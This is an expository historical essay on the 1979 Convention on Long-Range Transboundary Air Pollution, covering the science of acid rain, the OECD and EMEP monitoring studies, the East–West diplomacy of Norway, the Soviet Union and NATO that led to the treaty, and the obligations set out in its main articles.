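# The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution as East–West Environmental Cooperation

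## Acid rain and how it crosses borders

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution is a treaty on pollution that the wind carries from one country into another. European and North American governments signed it in Geneva in November 1979, and it has been in force since 1983. The signatories included the United States and the Soviet Union, which then led opposing military alliances. The treaty grew out of a dispute about acid rain, chiefly about sulphur emitted in industrial Europe that fell on Scandinavia.

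The convention is a framework that sets aims and institutions and leaves binding targets to later treaties, called protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. There are eight protocols, according to *Clearing the Air* (2004), a history by people who negotiated and ran the convention. It was published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosted the talks. The convention's first article limits the term "long-range" to pollution from so far away that it is generally impossible to tell how much each source or group of sources contributed. Governments therefore argued over national totals and hardly ever over the effect of one factory on one lake.

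### From fuel to acid

When coal and oil burn, each atom of sulphur in them combines with two oxygen atoms and leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide, a gas that weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it. Semb, in *Sulphur dioxide*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, puts the sulphur content of heavy fuel oil in the post-war decades at 2.5 to 3 per cent, so burning a tonne released 50 to 60 kilograms of the gas. Smelters add more, because many ores of copper, nickel, lead and zinc contain the metal bound to sulphur, and roasting them in air drives the sulphur off as sulphur dioxide. These releases are called emissions and are usually totalled in tonnes per year. Some tables count only the weight of the sulphur, which halves the number.

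In the air the gas oxidises further. By day it reacts with hydroxyl, a short-lived fragment of the water molecule, at something like one per cent an hour. In cloud droplets, where hydrogen peroxide and ozone do the work, the reaction can run much faster. The product is sulphuric acid, which splits in water into hydrogen ions and sulphate:

$$\mathrm{SO_2 \;\xrightarrow{\text{oxidation, water}}\; H_2SO_4 \;\longrightarrow\; 2\,H^+ + SO_4^{2-}}$$

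Hydrogen ions make rain acidic. Chemists express their concentration as pH, and each one-unit drop in pH means ten times as many ions. Rain in clean air has a pH of about 5.6 because carbon dioxide dissolves in it to form a weak acid. Rain with a pH of 4.3 has about twenty times as many hydrogen ions.

Sulphur dioxide stays in the air for a day or two on average. Sulphate, which travels as very fine particles, stays for perhaps three to seven days unless rain removes it sooner. A moderate wind of 7 metres per second covers 600 kilometres in a day, so the gas can travel from England to southern Norway, and the sulphate can travel much further. Ottar (1976), in *Organization of long range transport of air pollution monitoring in Europe*, concluded that large amounts of sulphuric acid can travel up to a few thousand kilometres.

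Deposition is the pollutant that reaches the ground. Wet deposition falls in rain or snow. In dry deposition, gas and particles stick to the leaves, soil or water they touch. The rate of dry deposition is roughly the pollutant's concentration near the ground multiplied by a "deposition velocity", which is about one centimetre per second for sulphur dioxide. Dry deposition therefore matters most near the sources, where the gas is most concentrated, and wet deposition matters more further away.

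A bucket can collect wet deposition, but dry deposition is harder to measure. As late as September 1977, researchers met in Edinburgh to discuss the problem of measuring what a forest canopy takes up, as the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology's *Acid Precipitation* records. Wet deposition also had to be estimated when the area was a whole continent. *Wet and dry sulphur deposition patterns over Europe* (1975) used data from 107 days between December 1973 and March 1974 to work out how the sulphate in rain at a few stations varied with the calculated sulphur dioxide in the air, then applied that relation to rainfall maps for all of Europe.

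### Tall chimneys

In December 1952, a smog of fog and coal smoke killed more than 2,000 people in London within a week. According to Semb, the remedies were modest. Treating coal before burning it could remove only part of the sulphur, so the Clean Air Act that followed dealt with smoke. British inspectors dealt with sulphur dioxide mainly by requiring taller chimneys for plants that emitted more. By the 1960s, new power stations across Europe had chimneys more than 100 metres tall.

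Releasing the plume higher reduces pollution near the plant because the gas has more room to dilute before it reaches the ground. In the simplest models, the peak concentration at ground level falls with the square of the plume's height, so doubling the height cuts the concentration to a quarter. But the plant still emits the same amount of gas. Gas that does not reach the ground nearby cannot be deposited there, and it has more time to turn into sulphate, the form that travels furthest.

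On 25 July 1977, Denis Howell told Parliament on behalf of the Department of the Environment that sulphur dioxide at ground level in towns had fallen by 40 per cent in ten years (Hansard, 1977). Total emissions had fallen by only about 13 per cent since 1973. Cleaner household fuel explains some of the difference, and the height at which the gas was released explains some of the rest. Across Europe as a whole, emissions had risen steeply through the 1960s.

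The alternative, washing sulphur out of the flue gas, was expensive. On 28 July 1977 the energy minister Alex Eadie gave the electricity board's estimate that it would cost £3,400 million to equip every coal- and oil-fired station in England and Wales, and £900 million a year to run the equipment, including repayment (Hansard, 1977). He added that the stations would still need their tall chimneys.

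The share of exported sulphur that came from those chimneys is less certain than the popular account suggests. Power stations produced about half of Britain's sulphur emissions, but the international study of the 1970s did not separate emissions from tall and low chimneys, and sulphur from low chimneys travels too.

### Why the lakes lost their fish

The damage acid rain does depends on the ground it falls on. Ottar noted that the soil in the Alps is rich in carbonate, which takes up hydrogen ions as it dissolves, and he expected no harm to lakes there. Scandinavia has little carbonate. Wetstone and Rosencranz explain in *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* that glaciers scraped away much of Sweden's topsoil and left granite and gneiss, which weather too slowly to neutralise much acid. A lake on such rock uses up its small buffering capacity with little outward sign, and then its pH drops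 quickly. The acid also leaches aluminium out of the soil, which damages the gills of fish. Eggs and fry usually die first, so a lake may hold a few old trout for years after it has stopped producing young ones. Wetstone and Rosencranz report that 18,000 of Sweden's 85,000 lakes had turned acid by 1983.

Norway's weather made the problem worse. Moist sea air rises over the southern hills and drops its rain there, and *Measurement of acid precipitation in Norway* (Semb, 1976) found that this rain removed sulphur from the air very efficiently. In winter the acid builds up in the snow. *Acid precipitation in Norway*, by Johannessen, Dale and colleagues, reported a snow survey from 1974 and 1975. When samples were melted, pollutants were two to three times as concentrated in the first meltwater as in the snow as a whole. Streams therefore receive much of the winter's acid in a short surge when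 the snow starts to melt.

Norwegians had suspected the cause for decades. *Acid Rain* (2018), IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's report of an anniversary symposium, notes that in 1927 Knut Dahl proposed acid water as a reason for the loss of fish, and that in 1959 Alf Dannevig tied a lake's acidity to its rain and soil. When a large Norwegian research project published its first results in 1975 and 1976, the geologist Ivan Rosenqvist and other Oslo professors attacked them, and foreign government representatives took up the criticism at a conference in June 1976. The project took on a new chairman, ran more field experiments and held to its finding on water in its final report of 1980. Its case on forests was much weaker, as Semb concedes.

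### Odén's article and the Swedish case study

Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist, turned scattered suspicions into a public issue. He could show a trend only because a network designed for other purposes had been sampling rain for years. Hans Egnér began sampling Swedish rain in 1947 to learn how much plant nutrient it delivered, and in the early 1950s he and the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby helped extend the sampling across Europe. Odén and a colleague, Torsten Ahl, later added stations for rivers and lakes in Scandinavia. According to the abstract of *Nederbördens och luftens försurning* (Odén, 1968), the European stations had by then about 15 years of measurements, which showed a core of very acid rain over central Europe that grew from year to year.

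The newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* printed Odén's article on 24 October 1967, with a map of the acidity of Europe's rain in 1962. He presented the material to a research seminar six days later, and the full report followed in 1968.

Within weeks the Swedish government raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of Western industrial economies, without success. Göran Persson, a Swedish official, then tried the OECD's air pollution committee. Most members thought sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would cure. According to an account given at the 2017 symposium, Persson was about to lose when he reminded them that instruments had detected fallout from Chinese nuclear tests on other continents. If radioactive dust could travel that far, sulphur could too, and the committee agreed to look further. The argument is a good one,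 though the story was recalled fifty years later and may have been embellished.

Sweden meanwhile prepared a case study for the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment, held in Stockholm in 1972. The meteorologist Bert Bolin chaired the group of eight that spent almost two years on it. They estimated how much of the sulphur falling on Sweden came from Swedish sources and how much from abroad. They attributed 600 to 800 extra deaths a year in Sweden to sulphur emissions, and calculated that if trends continued, half of the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical acidity within 50 years. They also estimated the cost of several scenarios for controlling emissions. Parts of the study drew criticism, and many readers outside Scandinavia doubted all of it, since Sweden was assessing harm to itself.

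### The OECD programme

The OECD study addressed that doubt. It began in 1972 with eleven countries: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Spain, Portugal and Italy stayed out because they thought the matter irrelevant to them. The Norwegian Institute for Air Research, under Brynjulf Ottar, coordinated the work. Norway was the leading complainant, but the study used instruments and data from the countries accused of causing the pollution.

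*Airborne measurements of air pollution over Denmark and the adjacent seas* (Heidam, 1977) describes how the study was designed. Each country surveyed its own sulphur dioxide emissions and ran some of the roughly 70 ground stations, which measured sulphur dioxide and sulphate in the air every day, and sulphate, salts and acidity in the rain. Measurements ran from July 1972 to March 1975. A computer model used the emissions and the daily weather to calculate what the stations should measure. The emissions data came from a map in *The LRTAP emission survey* (1974), which divides north-west Europe into rectangles of half a degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and gives an estimate for 1973 in each. The survey includes a warning against using the figures over distances of less than 100 kilometres.

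Much of the transport happens in short episodes, six to ten a year, most of them lasting one to three days. When forecasters predicted one, the stations switched to six-hour samples and aircraft took off. On 6 February 1975 a Danish military transport carried filters across the North Sea. In the middle of the plume from the continent, over open water with no local source, the crew sampled 30 times as much sulphur dioxide as outside it. The model had predicted the pattern quite well, in a region where nobody had measured before. For two more flights that month, the aircraft, ground and model figures showed no significant correlation. Heidam attributed this to layers of pollution at different heights, and thought there were too few data to judge the model.

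The final report, published in 1977, included the first table of sulphur imports and exports among Western European countries. The table listed transboundary fluxes, the amounts of a pollutant that the air carries across a border in a given time. Britain's entry shows why the two sides could disagree about the same flux. Eadie told Parliament that about 100,000 tonnes of British sulphur had fallen on Norway and Sweden in 1974, less than 4 per cent of Britain's emissions. But according to the same study, Britain accounted for about a quarter of the sulphur that fell on Norway. British sulphur caused a large part, perhaps the largest, of the harm to some Norwegian lakes.

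Howell had reason to call the margins of error very wide. A later ministerial answer, in Hansard's *air pollution* entry, put them at plus or minus 50 per cent. If that is a relative error, Britain's share of Norway's sulphur lay between an eighth and three eighths. That range leaves room to argue about the size of a remedy, but it excludes zero, and after 1977 few governments disputed that sulphur crossed borders in large quantities.

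### The missing half of the account

For any country *j*, the bookkeeping comes down to one sum:

$$D_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\,E_i + b_j$$

Here $D_j$ is the deposition on country *j*, $E_i$ is the emission of country *i*, $a_{ij}$ is the fraction of that emission which lands on *j*, and $b_j$ is a remainder that nobody can assign to a country. Stations measure at least the wet part of $D$, the model gives $a$, and each government reports its own $E$. The sum includes every upwind country, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. The OECD modellers constructed an emission field for all of Europe, but only member governments had surveyed their own sources for it, and all the stations were in the West. An error in a guess about Poland's emissions would cause an error in the share attributed to another country.

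The emissions that had to be guessed at were large. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland burned more and more low-grade, sulphurous coal as their better seams ran out. Semb estimates that their combined emissions grew tenfold between 1960 and 1985, when they exceeded those of all the other countries of north-west Europe together. Wetstone and Rosencranz name all three, and the Soviet Union, among the substantial sources of Sweden's acid. They also list the Soviet Union among the largest recipients of Sweden's sulphur, so pollution travelled in both directions between East and West. Cuts in the West alone would have left much of the problem in place.

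The OECD could not fill the gap because the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies were not members. Most of Western Europe belonged to the opposing alliance, NATO, with the United States and Canada, while Sweden, Finland, Austria and Switzerland belonged to neither alliance. UNECE was one of the few bodies in which all these countries met. The United Nations had set it up in Geneva in 1947 to help rebuild Europe's economy, and it kept its Eastern and Western members, including the United States and Canada, throughout the Cold War. Its region produced more than half of the world's man-made air pollution in the 1970s. UNECE could not compel its members to act, but it already ran seminars on removing sulphur from fuel and flue gas.

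In December 1974, while the OECD measurements were still running, experts from East and West met in Oslo and discussed first plans for a permanent monitoring system, with UNECE's support. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the broad East–West agreement on security and cooperation, called for such a programme. UNECE's members began it in 1977 as EMEP, which took over the OECD study's station network.

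## 1972–1978: why Moscow and Oslo wanted a treaty

The Soviet Union and its allies joined the monitoring network in 1977, five years after they had boycotted the Stockholm conference. The boycott was about the diplomatic recognition of East Germany, not acid rain. Valentin Sokolovsky, who later negotiated the air convention for the Soviet Union, writes in the UNECE history that Sweden refused visas to East Germany's delegates and that the other socialist states stayed away in solidarity. The UN General Assembly had invited only states that belonged to the United Nations or one of its agencies. West Germany qualified through the agencies, but East Germany belonged to none of them and did not join the UN until 1973.

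The Soviet Union had missed the Stockholm conference, but Sokolovsky recalls that Soviet delegates supported its declaration when it reached the General Assembly later in 1972. That year the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, debated pollution, and a government decree led to a state system for monitoring it. UNECE also set up its Senior Advisers on Environmental Problems in 1972, a committee where officials from both blocs could regularly discuss pollution. The treaty eventually came out of this committee.

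### The environment chapter of the Helsinki Final Act

Thirty-five governments signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) on 1 August 1975. It was not legally binding. The negotiators had sorted much of their business into "baskets". The second covered trade, science and the environment, and the third covered contacts between people, such as family visits, emigration and the work of journalists. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, writes in the UNECE history that one could see the Act as a belated peace treaty, because it recognised the borders left by the Second World War. The Soviet Union had long sought that recognition, and Western governments had insisted on the passages about human rights.

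The American commission monitoring the accords has put the full text of the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (2016) online. Its environment chapter includes a principle close to one from Stockholm: each state "ought to ensure" that activities on its territory do not degrade the environment of another. The Stockholm declaration had used a stronger word, calling this a responsibility. Still, the governments that had boycotted Stockholm now signed a document containing the idea.

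Air pollution is first on the chapter's list of fields for cooperation. The entry covers removing sulphur from fuels and exhaust gases, controlling nitrogen oxides, heavy metals and particles, and methods of monitoring pollutants that travel long distances. The governments agreed to exchange information, make their data-gathering methods more alike and bring more of the work into UNECE, but they did not agree to cut any emissions.

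The Final Act mentions acid rain only briefly, as Sokolovsky remarks, but the passage is more important than that remark suggests. Most of the chapter lists topics, from noise to nature reserves, and it ends with only two specific measures. One is a study of how governments predict the environmental effects of economic projects. The other is a large international programme to monitor and evaluate the long-range transport of air pollutants, starting with sulphur dioxide. The preamble of the 1979 treaty, as published on EU Monitor, refers to this programme.

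Willem Kakebeeke, a Dutch official who worked on the treaty and co-edited the UNECE history, says the Helsinki Final Act's reference to long-range transport of air pollution was included at the urging of Norway in particular. The wording supports his account. Under the Act, governments were to consider what the Oslo meeting of December 1974 had identified, and the text mentions that the Norwegian Institute for Air Research had invited the experts. The outline of an East–West network therefore existed eight months before the heads of government met in Helsinki.

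### Brezhnev's three conferences

In December 1975 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed all-European conferences on energy, transport and the environment in a speech at a party congress in Warsaw. The NATO Economic Committee's *Decision Sheet* (1976) dates the speech to 8 December and notes that Britain had circulated a paper on the proposals by the following March.

The Soviet government had wanted large European gatherings for many years and had only recently added the environment to its reasons for holding one. Evan Luard, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the proposals developed ones "first advanced in the late 1950's" (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 March 1977 vol 928 c72W*, 1977). That was before the worry about acid rain, and about a decade before Odén's newspaper article.

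Western governments objected partly because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. NATO's confidential *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (November 1976) complains that Moscow had supplied neither full details nor a rationale, and had not said which organisation would host the conferences. The allies wanted to keep all three subjects in UNECE or another existing body to which every signatory belonged. The memoirs and the files disagree about whether Moscow also wanted to use UNECE. Sokolovsky and Björkbom both remember the Soviet proposal as one for cooperation within UNECE. But in March 1977 a Danish official told the NATO committee that the Soviets still thought UNECE an unsuitable forum, and his Norwegian colleague suggested asking them why. The minutes record only what Western officials believed, but they were written at the time, while the memoirs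 came more than 25 years later. Moscow probably wanted a separate forum at first and accepted UNECE later.

Human rights gave the allies another reason to refuse. The same NATO paper finds no evidence that respect for human rights had improved anywhere in the Eastern bloc since Helsinki. It cites the Helsinki Groups, Soviet dissidents who tracked their government's compliance and reported more arrests and interference with their post and telephones. Emigration had risen in a few cases, but most families who wanted to be reunited were still waiting. A major conference on the environment would let Moscow claim that it was carrying out the Final Act while it ignored the parts that Western voters cared about most. Sokolovsky, writing from the Eastern side, also says that Western politicians pointed to human rights violations, called the proposal a propaganda manoeuvre and rejected it at UNECE's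 next session.

The allies nevertheless disagreed about how firmly to refuse. NATO's *Summary account of the meeting on 21st March, 1977* (1977) records their argument at a session held to prepare for the first review of the Final Act, in Belgrade later that year. The American representative saw no need for new commitments while the East was failing to honour the existing ones. He opposed any environmental conference, even inside UNECE, but said the other allies' views could influence Washington's final position.

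The British representative, speaking for the nine members of the European Community, agreed that the East's record was poor but did not think the West could answer Brezhnev by pointing to it. The Nine proposed to reject the Soviet conferences and to accept, at a suitable moment, a high-level meeting under criteria set by Janez Stanovnik, the Yugoslav who ran UNECE. Moscow could not then accuse the West of blocking the Final Act, and the subject would stay under UN control. A Canadian official warned that the Soviets might obstruct the rest of UNECE's work if they felt they were getting nowhere, so doing nothing could prove worse than meeting some of their demands.

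Neither the British nor the Canadians mentioned sulphur in their arguments. By the spring of 1977, several Western governments were willing to consider a high-level meeting on the environment, mainly because refusing outright would have been awkward.

### What Moscow wanted

Sokolovsky offers an environmental reason for the Soviet interest. In a preliminary study of acid rain across the country, the Institute of Applied Geophysics, part of the Soviet weather service, found that the European part of the Soviet Union received several times more acid deposition from abroad than Soviet sources sent west. The institute estimated the damage to farming in Belarus, the Baltic republics, northern Ukraine and eleven regions of European Russia at more than $150 million a year.

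The direction of the imbalance is believable, since winds over Europe blow mostly from the west. The monetary estimate is much harder to judge, because Sokolovsky does not explain how the institute calculated crop losses from deposition and gives no margin of error. Even if the estimate is right, the sum is modest. Britain's electricity board expected to pay £900 million a year to clean its flue gas, which was about ten times as much at the exchange rates of the time. Much of the imported sulphur must also have come from East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which lie directly upwind, and Moscow could put pressure on those three governments without a treaty that included Western countries such as Canada and Portugal.

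Sokolovsky's order of events also suggests that the study was not the origin of the policy. In his account, the conference proposal came first, and the West rebuffed it. Western delegates in the Senior Advisers then argued that practical cooperation should cover only problems that had priority in every European country. Soviet experts searched the papers from Stockholm and the Final Act for a subject that met this condition, and settled on acid rain, partly because the Scandinavians already cared about it so much. The damage study explains why acid rain suited Moscow, but it does not explain why Moscow wanted conferences on the environment, transport or energy.

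Björkbom thinks environmental concern had very little to do with either bloc's interest in a treaty. By his account, détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s, was already giving way to confrontation. Talks on arms and human rights were stuck, and both sides knew it would be dangerous to stop talking altogether. They could cooperate on the environment without upsetting the military balance. When Norway and Sweden suggested air pollution, nobody had a serious alternative, and most governments in both blocs made sure the resulting obligations would be light.

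Björkbom presents this as what was "most likely" and cites no document for Soviet thinking. He explains that documents are scarce because negotiators avoid writing about such motives while a process is still running, and outsiders rarely see the files. The declassified NATO papers now fill some of this gap, and they fit his account only in part. The Canadian warning matches it well, as does the Turkish view, in the same minutes, that the environment might be the one of Brezhnev's three subjects worth keeping. But Björkbom also says that Western governments responded favourably to the Soviet proposal, and in 1976 and early 1977 they did not. They regarded it as a political move that needed careful handling. The wish for a safe link better explains why the West eventually agreed to meet than why the Soviet Union asked for a meeting.

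In a 1976 report, NATO's analysts explained the Soviet request as part of an Eastern effort to use the Final Act for established aims, above all acceptance of the political status quo in Europe. Eastern governments stressed the passages they liked, such as those on the inviolability of frontiers and non-intervention in internal affairs, and passed quickly over human rights. The report classed Brezhnev's proposals as large initiatives in areas of special interest to the East, launched alongside small concessions in areas that interested the West. At the March 1977 meeting, the British representative added that Moscow was trying to tie its conferences to progress on the third basket. If that was right, the West would have had to attend Soviet-sponsored congresses to get progress on family visits and journalists' visas.

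This reading comes from alliance officials, adversaries of Moscow who had professional reasons to suspect a scheme. But they were writing in confidence for their own ministers, so they had little reason to exaggerate. Sokolovsky agrees with them on the basic fact, since he describes the conferences as a way of putting the Final Act into practice. They disagree about whether Moscow meant to carry out the whole Act or to substitute one part of it for another.

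Prestige is difficult to separate from this. The proposal carried the Soviet leader's name, and Canada's representative told the allies to take it seriously for that reason. Soviet diplomats pressed for a meeting at the highest possible level, although experts could have discussed sulphur without one, and the leading Western governments resisted for four years. Looking back, Sokolovsky says the acid rain treaty gave "the political initiative of the USSR" a real chance of success, which treats the treaty as a means of securing the conference.

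The evidence from the time favours the political explanations. The Soviet leadership wanted a prominent European meeting that would show the Final Act being put into practice in a field where it had little to lose. Acid rain was a convenient choice because it was damaging Soviet farmland, which probably also made the policy easier to defend at home. Neither Sokolovsky's account nor the NATO files show how the leadership weighed these reasons, and Soviet archives could still change this conclusion.

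### Brezhnev or the Norwegians?

The American historian Rachel Rothschild disputes the credit historians have often given Brezhnev for prompting East–West cooperation on air pollution. *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016), her university's summary of her research, says the push for joint monitoring came from a group of Norwegian scientists and environmental officials who worked on acid rain in the early and middle 1970s. In the journal *Technology and Culture*, Rothschild (2016) traces the monitoring network to a Norwegian proposal and calls it the first concrete collaboration between the communist and capitalist blocs after Helsinki.

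*Poisonous Skies* (Rothschild, 2019) argues that a quarrel between the large Western emitters and the countries downwind drove Norway to look for a partner in Moscow. The emitters had been reluctant to study acid rain and more reluctant to reduce it. The book draws on archives in eight countries and on interviews with government and industry scientists. A reviewer lists collections in Britain, Germany, Brussels, Norway, France, Sweden and Switzerland, but none in Russia, so the evidence is much better for what Oslo did than for how Moscow decided.

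The case for Brezhnev rests on his public speech, the long campaign that followed it and the memories of people like Sokolovsky. He cannot have originated the monitoring network, because the experts met in Oslo a full year before he spoke in Warsaw, and the Final Act endorsed their programme four months before his speech. Soviet consent was still essential. According to the university's summary, the Norwegians had to overcome Soviet objections to revealing the locations of power plants and to placing stations on Soviet soil.

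Credit for the treaty is harder to assign. By March 1977 Norway had its own proposal for a special UNECE meeting to harmonise national policies on emission control. The Norwegian representative told the NATO committee that this had "nothing to do with" the Brezhnev proposals. When a West German colleague asked whether the two might be linked, the Norwegian repeated that his country's plan was limited in scope and was no substitute for the Soviet one. He had a motive for separating them, since a NATO member could not be seen to act for Moscow. But the plans did differ. Norway wanted experts to prepare decisions on emissions and government representatives with the power to make them, while Moscow offered three broad conferences and few details.

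Yet the Norwegian plan needed a meeting at which governments could adopt it. The NATO minutes show the Nine moving towards a high-level meeting to deflect Brezhnev, and they contain no sign that Norway's arguments about sulphur had persuaded anyone. Rothschild's account and the older one are therefore largely compatible. Norwegians designed the network and put emission control on the agenda. The Soviet campaign made it politically difficult for Western governments to refuse a meeting altogether, and ministers who met would need an agreement to sign.

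### The understanding of 1978

Norway needed help because it had little to bargain with. Most of its electricity came from hydropower, so it had few sulphur emissions of its own to cut in exchange for cuts elsewhere. Björkbom says the same of the Nordic countries in general and adds that they had little political weight, individually or as a group. Norwegian voters had also rejected membership of the European Community in 1972, which kept Norway out of the meetings where Britain, France and West Germany settled their common position.

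In early 1978 the Soviet government invited Norway's environment minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, to visit. According to Sokolovsky's chapter, Brundtland told her hosts that acid rain from other countries was seriously damaging fisheries in Norwegian and Swedish lakes, and she called for a convention to reduce sulphur dioxide emissions. The two sides agreed to work together in the Senior Advisers and to seek a decision there to draft a convention on acid rain.

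They also divided the work: Norway would persuade the other Nordic countries, and the Soviet Union would look after the position of the other socialist states. Norway would present the proposal, because both sides knew that Community governments reacted badly to anything with a Soviet label. Sokolovsky describes an understanding between delegations about tactics and mentions no signed document. The understanding did not settle how large the cuts should be or who should make them.

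Norway had the easier task because Sweden had been campaigning on acid rain for a decade and Finland was also downwind of other countries' chimneys. Denmark was harder to bring along because it belonged to the Community. Moscow had to bring along East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, whose power stations any serious treaty would affect. All three later argued against firm commitments because, as Sokolovsky admits, they did not know whether they could meet them. But Moscow had enough influence to secure their support for starting negotiations, which was all the understanding required.

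The partnership helped both sides, because a proposal from Norway was harder to dismiss as propaganda than one from Brezhnev, and the Eastern bloc's support gave it backing beyond Scandinavia. The handbook chapter *Combatting “Acid Rain”* calls the partnership an "unexpected alliance". It was an odd one for Norway, a NATO member bordering the Soviet Union, whose diplomats had spent the previous spring assuring NATO that their plan was independent of Moscow's.

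At the next session of the Senior Advisers, Erik Lykke, the head of the Norwegian delegation, announced the proposal for a convention as his government's own initiative. The Nordic and socialist delegations supported him, but the Community countries, led by France, Britain and West Germany, attacked the plan.

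## 1978–1983: negotiating the convention and what it requires

Britain's delegates responded to Norway's proposal by questioning whether acid rain crossed borders at all. Sokolovsky recalls in the UNECE history that the Norwegians and Swedes replied that, by their own figures, several times as much sulphur dioxide fell on their territory as their countries emitted. The surplus had to come from abroad, but the comparison did not show which countries it came from. To name Britain as a source, the Nordic delegates needed a transport model like the OECD's. Soviet delegates added the argument from nuclear fallout that Göran Persson had used at the OECD.

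The British doubt is puzzling because the energy minister had already told Parliament that British sulphur fell on Norway and Sweden. Perhaps the delegates disputed the amounts and the harm, and Sokolovsky, an opponent writing 25 years later, remembered their denial as more sweeping than it was.

At the end of 1978 EMEP produced its first, preliminary results, which confirmed the Nordic case and, in Sokolovsky's phrase, put the British delegation "in a corner". The programme was little more than a year old and probably added few facts to the OECD's findings. But Britain could hardly dismiss it as a Scandinavian project, because Leslie Reed of the United Kingdom had chaired the task force that designed it and was a vice-chairman of its Steering Body.

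West Germany and France argued instead that acid rain was not an urgent task for all European countries, because only a few were really interested in it. Western delegates had earlier opposed Eastern proposals on the same grounds. The convention's supporters responded by citing Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration.

### Principle 21

Under Principle 21, states have the right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies. They also have a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. If governments accept that responsibility, the number of countries with dying lakes no longer matters, because a country that emits sulphur has a part in the problem even if its own lakes are healthy.

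That was a good answer to the French and West German objection, but it gave Norway little to use in court. The Stockholm Declaration was not binding. *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Byrne, 2015) cites a precedent, the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had done in the United States. The source of the fumes was known in that case, but Norway's acid came from thousands of chimneys in a dozen countries, and nobody could say which of them had killed the fish in a particular lake.

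Sokolovsky adds that the West German government was under pressure from the Green party in the Bundestag, which criticized it over damage to half the country's forests. He must have placed this criticism too early. In the same book, Dieter Jost, who negotiated for West Germany, dates the alarm about forests to 1982 and notes that no Green party yet sat at the federal level. In 1978 the government faced little pressure from voters over acid rain.

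Denmark did more to weaken the opposition because it belonged to the European Community but sided with the other Nordic countries, so the Community no longer had a united position. UNECE then decided that its Senior Advisers should consider drafting a convention. Sokolovsky calls this wording "diplomatically amorphous", but it was enough to start the drafting.

### Who wanted cuts

Norway, Sweden and Finland asked for concrete reductions in emissions. According to Kakebeeke's chapter in the UNECE history, the Soviet Union gave them some support and most Western countries refused. Sokolovsky remembers the United States and Canada as observers who did not want to quarrel with either side. Hans Martin, a Canadian scientist who advised his government, says Canada backed the Scandinavians in insisting on a convention because a convention might help in Canada's own dispute with the United States.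 Both accounts could be true if Canada wanted a treaty but did not press for specific reductions.

East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, with their high-sulphur coal, had the same reasons to fear binding cuts as Britain and West Germany. The socialist delegations agreed among themselves that the three countries generally shared the Community countries' problems. But they expected the two Western camps to compromise and, with the politics of the talks in mind, decided to support the Nordic side.

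East Germany and Poland feared emission cuts, but the Community's resistance let them support the Nordic countries' demand for cuts with little risk. As long as Britain, France and West Germany refused any binding figure, the two governments were unlikely to have to deliver. Their support also honoured Moscow's understanding with Norway, left Western governments arguing among themselves, and preserved the prospect of the high-level meeting that Brezhnev wanted. Sokolovsky does not spell out this calculation, but it fits his account of the delegations' reasoning.

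Kakebeeke says instead that the West refused because most of its governments did not believe the East would carry out the cuts it promised. They had some grounds for doubt, since the Soviet Union would not reveal where its emissions arose, which would have made the cuts hard for outsiders to check. But the expense of controls more likely explains why Britain, France and West Germany had opposed even the idea of a convention, because at that point no one had settled on a promise that the East could break.

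The procedure made the talks look more like an East–West contest than they were. Western delegations outnumbered Eastern ones by about three to one and settled their differences in closed meetings before bringing the result to the full session, where Eastern delegations sometimes rejected it. Delegates from both blocs had rigid instructions on particular articles.

One dispute did divide East and West, over the European Community's wish to join the convention in its own right, alongside its member states. The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council on the Results of the Discussions* (1979) reports "stiff opposition" from the Soviet Union and other Eastern delegations, and strong support from the United States and Western Europe, including the Nordic countries. The Western position prevailed, and Article 14 opens the convention to organisations formed by UNECE states,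 provided the organisations have the power to make treaties on the subject.

By early 1979 the negotiators had agreed on a framework convention.

### What the parties must do

Article 2 sets out the main duty. In the text reproduced by Université Laval, governments "shall endeavour to limit" air pollution, and must try to lower it over time and prevent it where they can. The word "shall" makes this a legal obligation, but only to try. Each government may take "due account of the facts and problems involved" and judges for itself what is possible. A country whose emissions rose could still claim to have complied. As Byrne notes, qualifications of this kind make a breach hard to establish.

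The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the Conclusion of the Convention* (1979) includes the other articles. Article 3 requires the parties to develop policies against air pollution "without undue delay" through information exchange, consultation, research and monitoring. Article 6 comes closest to a rule on chimney emissions. Each party undertakes to develop the best policies it can, including control measures "compatible with balanced development", and to use the best available technology that is economically feasible. The article applies particularly to new and rebuilt plants. A government that considered flue-gas cleaning too expensive, as Britain's did, could comply without installing it.

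Under Article 5, a country that suffers from long-range pollution, or faces a significant risk of it, can request talks with a country where a significant part of that pollution originates or could originate. The talks must take place at an early stage and can cover activities that the other country is only contemplating. Norway could therefore request talks about a British power station before it was built. Britain would have to discuss the plan but would not have to change it.

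Under Article 7 the parties cooperate in research, "as appropriate to their needs". The topics include cleaner technology, measuring instruments, transport models and the effects of sulphur on health, crops, forests, materials and water. One stated purpose is to establish dose–effect relationships, or how much harm a given amount of pollution causes. The article also covers the economic, social and environmental assessment of alternative ways to reduce pollution. It did not commit governments to cut emissions, but setting targets based on damage and cost would later require the results of this research.

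Article 8 requires the parties to exchange available information on emissions, either for each square of a map grid or as the amounts crossing their borders. The convention offers this choice because of Soviet secrecy. The exchange also covers major changes in policy and industrial development likely to alter long-range pollution, and the projected cost of controlling sulphur emissions nationally.

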